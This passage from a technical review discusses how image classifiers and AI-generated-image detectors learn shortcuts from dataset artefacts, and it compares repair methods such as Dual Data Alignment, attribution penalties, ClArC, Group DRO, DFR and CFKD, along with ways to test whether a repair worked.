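Closer matching raised accuracy by almost 20 points but hardly changed the AUC. The detector trained on text-based images already ranked new images well, but its threshold didn't suit them. Running the full diffusion process instead of only the autoencoder made little difference until Guillaro and colleagues added the inpainted versions. They blurred and compressed training images at random for every row of the table, so it doesn't show how much the pairs alone would reduce reliance on a compression shortcut.

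Reconstructing a photograph can create a new difference between the classes. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that photographs passed through an autoencoder contain more fine detail than the originals, probably because the autoencoder restored some of the detail that JPEG compression had removed. SAFE, a detector that uses frequency information, classified 93% of these reconstructions as generated, although they look identical to the photographs. It classified far fewer as generated after the researchers removed the finest detail. SAFE may have relied on the added detail, but removing detail may also have removed genuine traces of generation. Adding fine detail to real photographs and counting the false alarms would be a better test.

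Dual Data Alignment (DDA) corrects the difference in two steps. It first replaces the finest frequency patterns in the reconstruction with those of the photograph. It then blends the two images:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn

x_syn is the corrected reconstruction, and r is a random number between 0 and a set maximum. Chen and colleagues report that a detector trained only on such pairs improved on earlier ones by 12.4% on a version of GenImage with matched compression, and by 7.2% on images collected from the web. The largest gain, 17.7%, was on their own test set, EvalGEN. That set contains no photographs, so a detector could score higher simply by labelling more images as generated.

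The pairs also determine what the detector learns. DDA removes differences in subject, size and fine detail, so the main remaining difference between the classes is the autoencoder's trace. This explains why DDA did little better than chance once Nebioglu and colleagues had restored the original background around inpainted objects, which removed most of that trace.

### Random changes during training

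Augmentation randomly alters training examples each time the model trains on them. It helped when Ricker and colleagues applied random JPEG compression to both classes, but RawBoost's random distortions did not stop AASIST from learning the white noise. A random change may weaken the link between artefact and label without removing it, as with noise added to half of all recordings.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, argue that detectors still learn unknown shortcuts after developers have matched the known ones. They add noise to the network's internal representation of each image and train a second network to choose that noise. This raised average accuracy by up to 8.0% over earlier methods. As evidence of the unknown shortcuts, they report that the training loss fell to about 0.2 within 100 steps without the noise, compared with 0.3 when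 they added purely random noise. But the loss would also fall quickly if genuine traces of generation were easy to learn, so this does not establish that the detector was using shortcuts.

### A lens that paints over small cues

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, place a small network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a map A with values from 0 to 1 that marks where to change the image I, and another part produces replacement content R. The classifier receives

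I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

The classifier is trained to reduce its errors and the lens to increase them. The lens is penalized if the average of A exceeds a limit ρ, such as 2.5% of the image. The lens can therefore remove a small dot that reveals the class, but not a whole car.

The table shows a ResNet18 network's accuracy, in per cent, on clean test images. The ImageNet task was to tell geese from pelicans in greyscale images.

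| Data and artefact in training | Without lens | With lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, none | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR10, dot whose colour shows the class | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR10, dot whose position shows the class | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet, none | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, small logo | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet, text across the whole picture | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The lens worked well against small artefacts but much less well against text across the whole picture, so it would probably do little against faint noise. Its success also depends on the limit ρ. When the shortcut was the dot's position, the best ρ was about the size of the dot. Müller and colleagues found this value by measuring accuracy on clean images, which developers with a biased collection may not have. For real chest X-rays, Müller's team had no clean test and relied on Grad-CAM maps, whose highlighted areas moved from text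 in the corners towards the lungs. This shift is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, especially since cropping out most of the text did not help DeGrave and colleagues' network on outside data.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

If people can mark where the artefact is, developers can penalise the model for responding to that area. The best-known method is "right for the right reasons", which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, give its loss as

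L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second term, the mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies it pixel by pixel with the gradient of the model's output. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, and λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

The usual test case is Decoy MNIST. Each picture shows a handwritten digit with a small grey square in a corner. In training, the square's shade indicates the digit, with the ten shades 25 brightness levels apart. In the test the shades are random, so a network that relies only on the square is right about 10% of the time. The mask covers the square.

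Suppose a simplified model has only two inputs, d for the digit's shape and s for the shade, and computes f = a·d + b·s. The gradient of f with respect to s is b, so the penalty is λb². With b = 3 and λ = 10, it is 90. A two-class model that gives both classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so using the shade can't lower the loss by nearly as much as the penalty raises it. Training therefore pushes b towards zero but can still increase a, which isn't penalised.

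A real network can avoid this penalty. Its output might depend on the shade like a staircase, flat at each of the ten training shades and steep in between. The gradient is then zero on every training picture, although the shade alone determines the answer. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient within a certain distance of each picture:

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

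If ε lets the shade move up or down by 13 levels, the ranges around neighbouring shades overlap, leaving no gap where the network's output could jump. Finding the exact maximum is too slow for a large network, so the method approximates it by random sampling, by a gradient-based search or by calculating an upper limit. The reported results show an average gain of 6% in accuracy over earlier methods, and that masks for a fifth of the training examples can be enough.

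All these penalties need a mask that separates the artefact from the phenomenon. White noise or a colour tint covers the digit as well as the background, so a mask for the artefact would also stop the network from using the digit.

### Does the model change, or only its explanation?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* whether such training changes what a model relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made a coloured square, the type of background or a colour tint indicate the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training pictures. In one test, the cue was random.

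One method penalises attribution outside the garment, and another matches the attribution map to the garment's outline. A third trains the network on both the original pictures and copies in which everything except the garment is a plain colour.

The methods that act on the attribution map increased the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the random-cue test by at most 1.6 points. Training on the copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the random-cue test, which favours every method, so the 1.6 points may be too high. The copies helped most against the square and the background, and less against the tint, which remains on the garment when the background is gone.

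The researchers also tested the networks on pictures containing only the garment or only the cue. Training on the copies most reliably made the networks better at classifying the garment-only pictures and worse at classifying the cue-only ones. The methods that act on the map had smaller and less consistent effects. They mainly improved gradient-based maps, the kind used in training, and did less for maps made by covering parts of the picture. A developer who checked only gradient-based maps would therefore overestimate how well these methods had removed the shortcut.

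In one case, a network trained with all four of the study's methods together improved on both kinds of test, and its maps of pixel importance shifted towards the garment. But when the researchers altered pixels in order of importance, the maps predicted the network's decisions less well than before, so the explanations had apparently changed more than the network had.

### Repair methods under shared conditions

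Other methods need to know which examples carry the artefact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of repairing an already biased ResNet-18 network:

- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) divides the data by class and artefact and gives more weight to the groups with the most errors.
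- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, with equal numbers from each group.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activity that represents the artefact, much as a concept activation vector does, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer, and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

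Two of the five datasets use photographs of celebrities. One task is to recognise a smile, where the cue is a watermark's opacity, and the other is to recognise blond hair, where the cue is gender. Squares is an artificial dataset in which the phenomenon is a square's brightness and the cue is the background's brightness. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals, and the colouring of the images differs between them. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of development.

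Except for Follicles, each dataset had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was rare in one class and present in half the images of the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. The last row gives the mean over all nine versions, including those not shown.

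| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
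| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the correlation. Developers who had such a network would not need to repair the biased one. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. The ranking may therefore not hold with a human teacher or in an independent comparison.

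DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained it on images the network had already seen in training, so that every method had the same data. Its inventors recommend using examples the network hasn't seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of the reused images correctly, so there was little error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network misclassified about 18% of them, DFR came second.

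Every method in this comparison was given the correct artefact labels, except CFKD, which doesn't need them. Delzer and Bender then tried to get the labels from spectral relevance analysis, the clustering of attribution maps that had exposed the blue borders around aeroplanes. It worked well only for Squares. For blond hair it produced no usable labels, and for the symmetric smile data only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. In some of these failures, the analysis may have found other artefacts instead. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and the blond-hair photographs by background colour.

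Choosing the settings was just as difficult. The validation data had only two images in each rare group, so accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even on the larger Follicles dataset, the researchers, relying on validation accuracy, chose a P-ClArC network with 76.6% test accuracy when another setting would have given 81.1%.

### Checking the repair

After repairing the data, developers should repeat the nuisance-only baseline on the repaired files, including any properties that the repair itself may have introduced, such as double compression or painted patches. The test also needs enough examples. With 200 balanced test examples, the standard error at chance is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% could easily be luck. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is half a point, and 55% would mean that the properties still reveal the class.

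Developers can't use this baseline to check a fix to the training, because the data still contain the artefact, so after such a fix they have to test the model itself. The accuracies in the next table are invented, on the assumption that the artefact doesn't obscure the phenomenon.

| Matched test | Clean test | Reversed test | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 70% | 15% | The model still relies on the artefact |
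| 90% | 90% | 90% | The repair worked |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The model ignores the artefact but has learned little else |
| 80% | 88% | 95% | The model now treats the artefact as a sign of the other class |

The reversed test needs examples that are rare in a biased collection. Estimating a group's accuracy to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 examples, so developers may have to create some by adding or removing the artefact. They also need separate examples for choosing the settings and for the final test.

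These tests cover only artefacts that somebody has already identified. Data from a new source can expose others, if both classes were collected there under the same conditions. Otherwise a new artefact could raise or lower the score, as in the outside tests of the COVID-19 detectors. A low score on new data may also reflect unfamiliar equipment rather than a shortcut. Training a second model on part of the new data helps to interpret a low score. If the second model also does badly, the new recordings may be harder to classify. If it does well, the developers should run the nuisance-only baseline on the new data too, in case the second model has learned a shortcut of its own.
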